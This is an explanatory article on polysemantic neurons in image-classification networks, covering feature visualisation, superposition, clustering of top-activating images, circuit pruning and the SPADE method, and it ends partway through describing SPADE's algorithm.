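# Separating the concepts mixed in a vision-model neuron before visualising it

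## Why one neuron in an image network responds to several concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "grocery store". Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through millions of small multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by come from training on labelled photographs, so no programmer wrote the rules for recognising a cat. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network does it. Many researchers in the field start with the neuron, the smallest working part of the network, and ask what image content makes it respond.

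Feature visualisation is one way to find out what a neuron responds to. A computer search starts from random noise and keeps adjusting it until the neuron responds strongly, and the researcher looks at the resulting picture. This works very well for some neurons, but others respond to several unrelated things, and a single picture then mixes them or shows only one. Several groups have therefore tried to split such a neuron, or the network that feeds it, into simpler parts before making a picture of each part.

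### Neurons, channels, weights and activations

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each with many neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a number of its own, called a weight, and adds up the products. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, and replace any negative total with zero, a step that engineers call ReLU (rectified linear unit). The result is the neuron's activation on that photograph:

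a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

An input with a positive weight excites the neuron, and one with a negative weight inhibits it. An input with a weight close to zero has little effect. Training sets the weights. A program runs labelled photographs through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one photograph to the next.

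Much of the work on visualising neurons concerns convolutional networks, where each neuron receives input from only a small window of the layer below. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, which produces a map of activations called a channel. Since one set of weights produces the entire map, a channel is a single detector, and people who study image networks often use "neuron" and "channel" interchangeably.

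The weights can be surprisingly easy to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of its early neurons respond to curves in one particular orientation. Their positive weights on simpler curve detectors lie along the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. In later layers, dog-head neurons take input from neurons that detect eyes, snout, fur and tongue. After thousands of hours of this work, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron is understandable, though they presented this as speculative and acknowledged that many in the field doubted it.

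### Making a picture that excites a neuron

Training holds the photographs fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualisation holds the weights fixed and changes the image. If f(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron on an image x, the goal is the image x⋆ with the highest activation, and the search approaches it in small steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the goal and the step as

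x⋆ = argmaxₓ f(x)

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

The derivative ∂f(x)/∂x gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the activation changes as that pixel's value increases. The step size η scales how much each pixel changes per step. Repeating these steps to increase the activation is called gradient ascent, and it can stop at a local maximum instead of the highest one. Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 steps for each picture.

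When run exactly as written, the search produces fine, meaningless noise that the neuron responds to very strongly. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) attribute this generally to the huge number of possible images, which lets the search easily find one that satisfies the formula but resembles nothing. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) add a more specific cause, which is that layers that skip or pool neighbouring positions leave checkerboard patterns in the derivative, and the search copies these into the image. They say they do not fully understand this effect.

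The remedy is a penalty R(x) that grows as the image becomes less natural:

x⋆ = argmaxₓ [ f(x) − R(x) ]

Nguyen and colleagues penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly shifted the image during the search, which gives little advantage to patterns that activate the neuron only at one exact alignment. Stronger constraints, learned from real photographs, produce more realistic pictures, but some of what appears may come from the constraints rather than the neuron.

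Instead of optimising a picture, a researcher could look through a dataset for the photographs that activate the neuron most, its top-activating images. These are real and varied, but they also contain things that only happen to appear alongside whatever the neuron responds to. An optimised picture is better at separating the two, but it can also mislead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 whose optimised picture has two eyes under downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from each other, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The neuron mostly responds to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it was of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

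### Related facets and unrelated ones

Many neurons in an image network respond to several distinct kinds of image content, which researchers call facets. A neuron's facets may or may not share a theme.

The neuron for the class "grocery store" responds to several concepts because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, it has to respond both to a storefront seen from the car park and to rows of produce indoors. The "bell pepper" neuron has to cover red, green and yellow peppers. Earlier visualisations did not account for this and produced odd mixtures of colours, scales and fragments of objects. Erhan and colleagues had found in 2009 that starting the search from different random images usually led to the same final picture, so repeating it did not help much.

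Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when its facets are unrelated. The best-known example is channel 55 in the mixed4e layer of InceptionV1. An ordinary search gives one picture for it, but when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added the reward for variety, they got cats, foxes and cars. They concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets". *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting such neurons, gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

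The pictures for channel 55 suggest that it responds to cats and cars separately, rather than to some property they share. Olah and colleagues could point to the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars in these pictures. A shared property ought to have produced something in between. That possibility is worth considering because it is people who judge cats and cars to be unrelated, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that networks may represent concepts for which people have no words.

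The border is less clear in other cases. When Nguyen and colleagues made a separate picture for each facet of the grocery-store neuron, the network's top label was "custard apple" for one picture and "fig" for another, with "grocery store" second. People may disagree about whether fruit and shopfronts count as one concept. In the glossary of Olah and colleagues, a "multifaceted" neuron is any neuron that responds to several different cases, such as a dog-head neuron that responds to heads facing left or right. A "polysemantic" neuron is a multifaceted neuron whose cases are unrelated.

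The network's computation is hardest to follow when a neuron responds to unrelated concepts. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one by one.

### How a neuron comes to mix unrelated things

The most popular explanation is superposition. The activations of a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The layer can store a feature, meaning some property of the input such as a floppy ear, as a direction in this space rather than on an axis of its own. Such a direction is a fixed pattern of activation across several neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) develop the hypothesis that networks use these directions to store more features than they have neurons. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions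 at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so when one is present, the activations look as if several others were faintly present too. Since the features outnumber the neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider a network that has a single number to record two features, each of which appears independently in a fraction p of inputs. The network can record one feature and ignore the other, for an average squared error of p. It can also record the first as +1 and the second as −1, which fails only when both appear and cancel out, for an average squared error of 2p². Sharing the number therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. For features that appear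 in 5 per cent of inputs, the error drops from 0.05 to 0.005.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks on artificial data to compress a list of features x with a matrix W and rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with a loss that gave more weight to the more important features. One network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

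Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this into a kind of budget. If Wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i, the feature's capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is the share of one dimension that it has to itself. It equals 1 when no other feature overlaps it, and 2/5 for each corner of the pentagon. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. In a simplified model, the loss is lowest when the most important features get a full dimension each, the middling ones share, and the least important get nothing. A feature shares if its importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ. Here λ is the threshold at which the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, and k is the kurtosis, a statistic that is high for quantities that are usually near zero but occasionally large. At k = 21,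 features share over a tenfold range of importance. At k = 3 (the value for a bell curve) or below, no features share.

All of this concerns toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The most suggestive evidence from a real image network is a circuit that Olah and colleagues traced in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, which looks for wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such detector, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again, which is hard to explain if the two were simply difficult to tell apart. However, a single circuit is little evidence of how common the pattern is.

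Features can also be out of line with the neurons when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores two features, cats and cars, at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but turning the axes back would separate the features perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the architecture fixes the axes and training fixes the feature directions, so the two need not match. ReLU encourages them to match because it acts on each neuron separately, but in image networks its effect seems to be partial. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions in a layer often look meaningful, but less often than single neurons do.

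Chance may also cause a neuron to respond to several concepts. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) argues that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so some neuron will happen to match a given feature slightly better than the others do, and training strengthens that match. If the same neuron is the best match for two features, it can end up responding to both. With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in m chance of starting out on the same neuron. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, or sixteen neurons per feature, about eight pairs would share a neuron at the start. Some of these pairs may separate during training. If two features often appeared in the same image, sharing a neuron would raise the loss, and training would tend to pull them apart.

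In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe another cause of polysemantic neurons, which they found while trying to build language models without superposition. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different prediction. The loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so the mixed neuron does better. The argument depends on the loss being cross-entropy, which is also the usual choice for image classifiers.

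These causes can all operate in the same network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) discusses several of them and adopts superposition as a working hypothesis. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The cause matters in practice because a layer whose features are merely rotated needs only a new set of axes, as many as it has neurons, while a layer in superposition needs more parts than it has neurons.,Looking at a mixed neuron alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

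### A neuron with three inputs

Whatever the cause, the effect on the picture is the same. An invented neuron, for example, might have three inputs from the layer below, one for matchsticks, one for flames and one for a texture that both kinds of image share. Its weights are (2, 2, 1), and it has no bias. A photograph of a matchstick produces the inputs (3, 0, 1), which give an activation of 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. A photograph of a flame produces (0, 3, 1), which give 0 + 6 + 1 = 7, so the activation alone cannot distinguish the two photographs.

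We can now search for the input that activates this neuron most. We fix the input's length at 1 (the squares of its three numbers add up to 1), because doubling the input doubles the activation, which could otherwise grow without limit. The derivative of the activation is (2, 2, 1) wherever the neuron is active, so every search moves in the same direction and ends at the weights, scaled down to length 1.

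| Input | Matchstick, flame, texture | Length | Activation | Activation if scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchstick photograph | (3, 0, 1) | 3.16 | 7 | 2.21 |
| Flame photograph | (0, 3, 1) | 3.16 | 7 | 2.21 |
| Result of the search | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The optimised input is half matchstick and half flame, and it resembles neither photograph. This blend excites the neuron more than either facet alone at the same length, so a better optimiser would find the same blend, only faster. In a real network, where many layers and ReLU steps come before the neuron, the search may also climb towards one facet and miss the others.

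The invented neuron's two facets arrive through separate inputs, apart from the shared texture. In a real neuron, the facets might be mixed together in every earlier layer, and researchers have tested this by experiment. If real facets do arrive through separate inputs, it should be possible to isolate each one and make a picture of it.

A clean picture does not necessarily explain the original neuron. A neuron with weights (5, 0, 0) would produce a clean picture of a matchstick, but its activation on the matchstick photograph would be 15 instead of 7, and the picture would not explain the neuron with weights (2, 2, 1). Any method that removes or rearranges weights may likewise produce pictures that do not describe the original network, which researchers call the dense model when all its weights are still in place. A method therefore needs to separate a neuron's facets and also provide a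 way to check that the result is true of the dense model.

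## Sorting a neuron's images into groups and extracting a subnetwork for each

If a neuron has several facets, the photographs that activate it most will usually include examples of each. The simplest way to separate the facets is to sort these photographs into groups, without changing the network. Researchers first sorted them by the activations of a whole layer, and later by how much each input contributed to the one neuron they were studying. Sorting does not show how the network responds to each group. In 2022, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez used such groups to extract a subnetwork for each one.

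### Starting the search from different groups of images

Nguyen and colleagues called their 2016 method multifaceted feature visualisation. They worked with a close variant of AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012. To visualise the neuron for a class such as "bell pepper", they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class and followed these steps:

1. Run each photograph through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the last layer but one.
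2. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs differ most.
3. Place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, an algorithm that puts similar items close together.
4. Divide the map into ten groups with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats.
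5. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run the usual search for an image that excites the neuron, starting from each of the ten averages instead of from noise.

Changing the starting image produced very different pictures, even though the network and the quantity to maximise stayed the same. The pictures for "movie theater" included rows of seats facing a stage and the outside of the building by day and by night. Those for "bow tie" included one person, two people and cats, all wearing bow ties.

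The method also works for neurons inside the network, which have no class of their own. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that excited each neuron most. They saw no clear facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the pictures for a single neuron differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers they showed different kinds of object. One neuron in the sixth layer gave a picture that looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. Its top 15 images included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. Either the sorting had failed to separate these subjects, or the neuron responds to anything underwater. Nguyen and colleagues tried two other techniques but could not tell which.

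The starting image influences the search's result but doesn't fully determine it. When Nguyen and colleagues started from blends of two ostrich photographs, the search mostly settled on one type of scene or the other, as the method requires. But when they started from a stuffed pepper, they got a whole pepper. For some neurons inside the network, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. In the extreme case of the matchstick-and-flame neuron with weights (2, 2, 1), every search that can start ends at the same blend.

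The starting image can also influence the result too much. It is an average of photographs, and the finished picture tends to keep its colour layout, so a blue background may come from the photographs rather than from the neuron. Finally, a person has to choose the number of groups. Ten was a convenient number, and k-means will return ten groups whether or not the neuron has ten facets.

### Sorting by the activations of a whole layer

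In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) turned each group into a concept vector, which is more useful than a starting image. They studied a layer with 2,048 channels near the end of Inception V3, a convolutional network. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most from a reduced ImageNet with 130 images per class. They described each image by the activations of all 2,048 channels, averaged over image positions.

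To choose the number of groups, they repeatedly merged the closest groups of images until those left were further apart than a set threshold. They then ran k-means with that number, discarded outliers and dropped any group with fewer than five images. They averaged the activations in each remaining group and scaled the result to length 1 to get a "concept vector". This is a direction in the layer's activation space, so a researcher can search for an image that excites it, just as they would for a neuron.

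Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and net-like patterns, but the method dropped the net-like patterns because there were too few of them. An ordinary feature visualisation was unintelligible, whereas the one for the apple direction showed round shapes with a dimple where a stem would sit, and the one for the sports direction showed large green areas like playing fields. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes, and the method separated scuba divers from coral at one threshold but merged them at a higher one. The threshold therefore determines how fine a distinction counts as a facet.

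Eight people, three of them experts, looked at images for concepts from the first eight neurons. They picked out the image that didn't belong every time and agreed with the proposed labels 97 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the groups are coherent, though it comes from very few people.

It is less clear that the directions describe the neuron. O'Mahony and colleagues used neuron 35 to select the apple photographs, but the apple direction records how the whole layer responds to them. That includes its response to leaves, tables and anything else common in those photographs, whether or not they affect neuron 35. A clean picture of the apple direction therefore shows that the layer represents apples, but not which inputs made the neuron fire.

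### Sorting by what each input contributed

A contribution vector restricts the comparison to what affected the neuron. It multiplies each input by the neuron's weight for it and leaves the products as a list instead of adding them up. For the neuron with weights (2, 2, 1), the matchstick inputs (3, 0, 1) become (6, 0, 1), and the flame inputs (0, 3, 1) become (0, 6, 1). Both lists add up to 7, but they are very different. Cosine similarity measures this. It is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles:

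cos = (6×0 + 0×6 + 1×1) / (√37 × √37) = 1/37 ≈ 0.03

In this example the raw inputs would also separate the photographs, with a similarity of 0.10. Contributions work better when the photographs contain something the neuron ignores. Suppose the layer below also has a sky detector, to which our neuron gives a weight of 0, and some photographs have a large sky that activates the detector at 6.

| Pair of photographs | Similarity of inputs | Similarity of contributions |
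|---|---|---|
| Matchstick and flame, both without sky | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Matchstick without sky and matchstick with sky | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Matchstick with sky and flame with sky | 0.80 | 0.03 |

Sorting by inputs would put the matchstick with sky in the same group as the flame with sky, but the sky has zero weight, so sorting by contributions would put the two matchsticks together instead.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, measured the difference in a language model (GPT-2 small) rather than an image classifier. Foote grouped the text passages that activated each neuron, first by the layer's activations and then by those activations multiplied by the neuron's weights. Multiplying by the weights reduced the typical distance within a group from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73. One neuron had a common behaviour and a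 rare one in a ratio of almost 50 to 1, so someone reading only a handful of its top passages would have concluded that it had a single meaning.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, brought the same idea to image networks. For a neuron k in layer L, they score each neuron i in the layer below as

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the activation of the lower neuron, and the derivative is the rate at which neuron k's activation rises with it. If only neuron k's own weights lie between the two layers and neuron k is active, the derivative is the weight, and R is the contribution vector from our example. The derivative lets a program compute R even when other operations lie between the layers.

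Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the penultimate layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, three sizes of a widely used convolutional network. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet images that activated it most, computed R for each image and ran k-means, usually with k = 2. Each group's centre represents a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the group with the nearest centre. The images for one ResNet-50 neuron split into printed letters and orcas, and those for another split into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog.

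To check the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each photograph to the part relevant to the neuron and passed the crop through CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. CLIP distances should be small within a good group and large between groups. PURE did better on this measure than grouping by activations in all three networks and for every k from 2 to 5. It scored nearly as well as grouping the crops with DINOv2, a separate vision network that Dreyer and colleagues treated as the ideal.

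They also found that activations do worse because image content that doesn't affect the neuron can still change them, which is the sky problem from the table. For example, one neuron in ResNet-101 responds to vegetation on a horizon. The photographs that excite it may also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the layer's activations without affecting this neuron.

CLIP is a questionable way to evaluate the groups, however, because it measures whether two images are similar in its own representation, not whether the neuron treats them alike. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a neuron that seems to respond to triangles in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and windmills in separate groups, although the neuron probably responds to the same shape in both, so a method that correctly kept them together would score lower.

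PURE also separates some neurons badly. When many of the top images come from one class, such as "lacewing" or "buckeye", they are so similar that they form one group and all the remaining images form the other. With k fixed at 2, PURE cannot properly separate a neuron with three facets. *DUNE*, which also starts from contribution vectors, uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points without needing their number in advance.

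It is unclear how many neurons need splitting. O'Mahony and colleagues saw some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they examined. Dreyer and colleagues found that splitting made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer. The two groups used different networks and criteria, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes a score for each neuron's polysemanticity. Part of the score compares how well a neuron's image patches cluster before and after a random rotation of the data. But a rotation leaves all the distances between patches unchanged, so the comparison can't show whether the clusters are real.

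They also pasted patches into images and measured the response of ten ResNet-50 neurons. A patch from the same cluster as the original raised the activation slightly, while a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They took this as confirmation, but a polysemantic neuron should respond strongly to both. Perhaps the new patch clashed with the rest of the image. Ten neurons are too few for the result to be conclusive.

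Another limitation of PURE's groups, or virtual neurons, is that they label photographs but have no activation of their own for a search to maximise. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate each group with cropped photographs. To make an optimised picture of one facet, a researcher needs a part of the network that responds to that facet.

### Cutting out a subnetwork

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, got such a part by pruning. Engineers normally prune a network to make it smaller or faster while keeping its accuracy. Hamblin and colleagues kept the activation of one chosen neuron instead and did not care what happened to the rest. If θ is the full list of weights, θ̄ the pruned list and f the neuron's activation, they wanted to

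minimise Σₓ | f(θ; x) − f(θ̄; x) |

over a set of images x, with at most κ weights left and every θ̄ⱼ equal to either θⱼ or 0.

The last condition, which forbids retraining, is the most important. Engineers usually retrain a network after pruning so that the remaining weights can make up for the missing ones. Because Hamblin and colleagues did not retrain, every connection in their subnetwork exists in the dense model with the same weight. This rules out cases like the neuron with weights (5, 0, 0), whose clean picture of a matchstick comes from a weight that the original never had.

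They removed whole kernels rather than single weights. A kernel is the small grid of weights that connects one channel to one channel in the next layer, so removing it deletes one line from a diagram of the network. There are far too many combinations of kernels to try them all, and Hamblin and colleagues instead gave each kernel a score and kept the highest. Their preferred score, ActGrad, is

S = average over image positions of | a · ∂f/∂a |

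where a is the kernel's output at one position. The product estimates how much f would change if that output were zero. It is the same product of activation and derivative as in PURE, without the sign, and computed for every kernel between the pixels and the neuron instead of for one layer.

They compared ActGrad with two other scores. SNIP uses the kernel's weights in place of its output, giving | w · ∂f/∂w |. FORCE repeats SNIP in ten rounds and removes some kernels each time, because a kernel that matters little in the full network may matter more once others are gone. To score a kernel on a set of images, they add up its scores from each image.

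Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 channels in each of five networks: AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet18 and a version of AlexNet trained further to make its weights sparser. They scored the kernels on 2,000 images and measured how closely the pruned channel's activations followed the originals. All three scores performed about equally well, and better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. In the sparser AlexNet, they could remove half the kernels behind any of the 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers and still get a correlation above 0.99.

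Some channels needed far fewer kernels. Channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 12,864 kernels leading to it, and Hamblin and colleagues approximated it with 13. This removes 99.9 per cent of the kernels, though they use "sparsity" for the share kept rather than the more usual share removed. With only 13 kernels, they could draw the whole computation from the pixels up. The channel looks complicated in an ordinary feature visualisation, but the diagram suggests that it mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre.

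In the sparser AlexNet, removing 99 per cent of the kernels cut a channel off from the image completely in about 6 per cent of cases, and removing 99.9 per cent did so in about 81 per cent.

Correlation is also a fairly lenient test, because a subnetwork whose activations were always a tenth of the original's would still score a perfect 1. That leniency may be acceptable for finding out what excites a channel, but a high correlation does not show that the subnetwork could replace the channel in the dense model.

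### Terriers and metal cylinders

The pruning described so far preserved a channel's response to all kinds of image. Hamblin and colleagues then pruned separately for each facet to test whether a polysemantic neuron responds to something its facets share. If it does, the same kernels should produce the response to each facet, and pruning could not remove one response while keeping the other. If the network instead detects the facets separately and then combines the results, pruning should be able to remove either response and keep the other.

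The invented neuron is an example of the second case. On matchstick photographs, its three inputs score 6, 0 and 1. Keeping the top two leaves weights of (2, 0, 1), which still give 7 for a matchstick but only 1 for a flame. A search for the input that most excites this subnetwork finds (0.89, 0, 0.45), a matchstick with some texture and no flame. If we instead score the inputs on one photograph of each kind, the totals are 6, 6 and 2. Keeping the top two leaves weights of (2, 2, 0), which give 6 for both photographs and so don't separate them.

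To find real candidates, Hamblin and colleagues took the 300 strongest activations of each channel in the sparser AlexNet, each from a different image. They looked for channels whose images formed clear clusters based on the whole layer's activations. One was channel 9 in the fifth convolutional layer, which responded to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

They pruned once for the terriers and once for the cylinders, at 70 sparsity levels, removing 50 to 99.5 per cent of the kernels. At each level they measured how far the activations differed from their original values, as a fraction of the original average. The terrier subnetwork kept its response to terriers at high sparsity, but lost its response to cylinders at much lower sparsity. The cylinder subnetwork did the reverse. Feature visualisations of the two subnetworks also looked clearly different.

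Hamblin and colleagues then measured the overlap between the two subnetworks by dividing the number of kernels in both by the number in either. They compared the subnetworks at the last level where each was still within 15 per cent of its original activations. The two shared most of their kernels in the first layer, which detects edges and simple spots, and diverged in later layers.

The subnetworks' shared first layer may partly result from how ActGrad scores kernels. In a separate test on 20 random channels, Hamblin and colleagues found that ActGrad kept almost all the first-layer kernels even after removing 90 per cent of kernels overall. When they rescaled the scores within each layer, only 35 to 60 per cent of the first-layer kernels survived. Two subnetworks that each keep nearly the whole first layer will overlap there whatever they detect. Their divergence in later layers is more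 informative because it was not an automatic result of the scoring method.

Pruning for any two sets of images might produce two different subnetworks, whatever the images show. To test this, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and cylinder images, divided them randomly into two halves and pruned for each half. The two subnetworks shared most of their kernels in every layer, and each preserved the activations for both halves. The separation in the main experiment therefore came from the content of the images.

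This is strong evidence against the idea that channel 9 responds to a hidden property shared by terriers and metal cylinders. The network appears to detect them through largely different subnetworks that both feed into the channel. Hamblin and colleagues got the same result for a second channel, which responds to monkey faces and written text.

Both channels came from the sparser AlexNet, though. Hamblin and colleagues had trained it for a further 50 passes through the data with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56.6 to 53.0 per cent, and between 37 and 46 per cent of the kernels in its last three convolutional layers fell close to zero. It is hard to say how this affects the result. The penalty may have removed incidental connections between the two routes, making them look more separate than in an ordinary network. It could also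 have led the routes to share kernels, since sharing requires fewer weights. Repeating the analysis on the original AlexNet would have helped. Hamblin and colleagues also selected channels whose images already formed clear clusters, which favours separation.

Separate subnetworks do not prove that a neuron is polysemantic, either. Hamblin and colleagues also studied an AlexNet channel that detects concentric circles, which most people would consider one concept. They gave it short arcs of different sizes and orientations and pruned for one arc at a time, much as the later method SPADE prunes for a single photograph. A subnetwork for one arc responded to arcs of other sizes but not to those at other angles. Subnetworks for two different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels. The circle detector apparently consists of separate arc detectors. Pruning can show that two responses use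 different kernels, but a person still has to decide whether the responses represent one concept or two.

### Circuits in 2025 and 2026

AlexNet was ten years old when Hamblin and colleagues published, and more recent work covers larger and more varied networks. Much of it no longer starts from a single neuron. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) start from one photograph and look for groups of connected neurons, or circuits, that each represent something in it. They take every neuron whose activation on the photograph ranks in the top 1 per cent across all images, and trace each one forward through the network.

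Two neurons in neighbouring layers count as connected if they pass two tests. The first sets the earlier neuron to zero and measures how far the later one falls. The second compares the images that excite the two neurons most:

overlap = (top images in both lists) / (top images of the earlier neuron)

The second test removes pairs where one neuron strongly affects another but the two respond to unrelated things. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

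Kwon and colleagues then switched off all the neurons in the circuits. ResNet-50's average output score across 100 photographs fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 15.66, and the same number from outside the circuits only to 16.12. The circuits therefore contain neurons that matter to the output, but the experiment does not test whether each circuit represents a single concept. The evidence for that comes mainly from 33 people, who rated the circuits 4 out of 5 on average for covering the different concepts in a photograph.

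The method adds each neuron to a circuit whole, even if the neuron responds to both dogs and violins. If half of such a neuron's top images are violins, its overlap with a neuron that detects only dogs cannot exceed one half. Kwon and colleagues set the overlap threshold at the layer's average, partly because a stricter threshold might discard valid connections in networks with many polysemantic neurons.

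*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) stays closer to the original idea of sorting. It clusters the image patches that strongly activate a neuron, then uses a model such as CLIP to find the two text descriptions that best match each cluster. It therefore produces candidate labels for each facet instead of a picture.

Several groups have also moved from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looked for the circuit behind a single class several times, using different samples of images. These circuits overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, on the measure Hamblin and colleagues used for shared kernels, and were much less similar to circuits for other classes. A network may therefore have several partly different circuits that do the same job, and a pruning method will return one of them. This makes the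 random-halves control more valuable, because it shows how much two subnetworks differ without any difference in content.

Polysemantic neurons are a problem in all these circuits because each one adds its unrelated facets. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives this as the reason for building circuits from learned features instead of neurons, an approach first developed for language models. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also builds circuits from features in vision transformers, and looks for ones that hold for all images, such as one leading from fur texture to four-legged animals to dogs. It found that the weights between features were a poor guide to these circuits on their own, because a large weight can connect two features that are rarely active in the same image.

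## Pruning the network for a single image: how SPADE works

SPADE, short for Sparsity-Guided Debugging, needs only one photograph, whereas Hamblin and colleagues needed a group of images for each facet, so someone had to find the facets first. Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *SPADE* to find out why a network gives a photograph a particular label, especially a wrong one. The method removes many of the network's weights while keeping every layer's output on that photograph roughly the same. A researcher can then apply any explanation method to the pruned network, such as feature visualisation or a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it mattered to an output.

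Moakhar and colleagues conjecture that the weights behind a neuron's other facets have little effect when the network processes this photograph, so pruning mostly removes them. A picture optimised on the pruned network should then show only the facet in the photograph.

### The algorithm

1. Make many altered copies of the photograph.
2. Run the copies through the dense model and record the inputs and outputs of every layer.
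3. For each layer, find a sparse set of weights that comes as close as possible to turning the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs.
4. Replace the layer's original weights with the sparse ones.
5. Run the chosen explanation method on the pruned network.

For layer i, the third step is

W̃ᵢ = argmin ‖W Xᵢ − Yᵢ‖², over all W with ‖W‖₀ ≤ K(1 − s)

Xᵢ holds the layer's recorded inputs, with one column per copy, and Yᵢ holds the dense layer's outputs for the same columns. W is a candidate set of weights with one row per neuron, so W Xᵢ is what the layer would output with those weights. The double bars and the square mean that the program squares every difference between the two outputs and adds up the squares. ‖W‖₀ is the number of weights in W that are not zero, K is the total number of weights in the layer, and s is the sparsity. At s = 0.99, one weight in a hundred may survive. W̃ᵢ is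 the candidate with the smallest total error. (Moakhar and colleagues write the limit as K·S, which only makes sense if S is the share of weights kept.)

The same formula covers convolutional layers, where each row of W lists all the weights of one channel and each column of Xᵢ holds the values in one window of the layer below. A single copy therefore supplies many columns.

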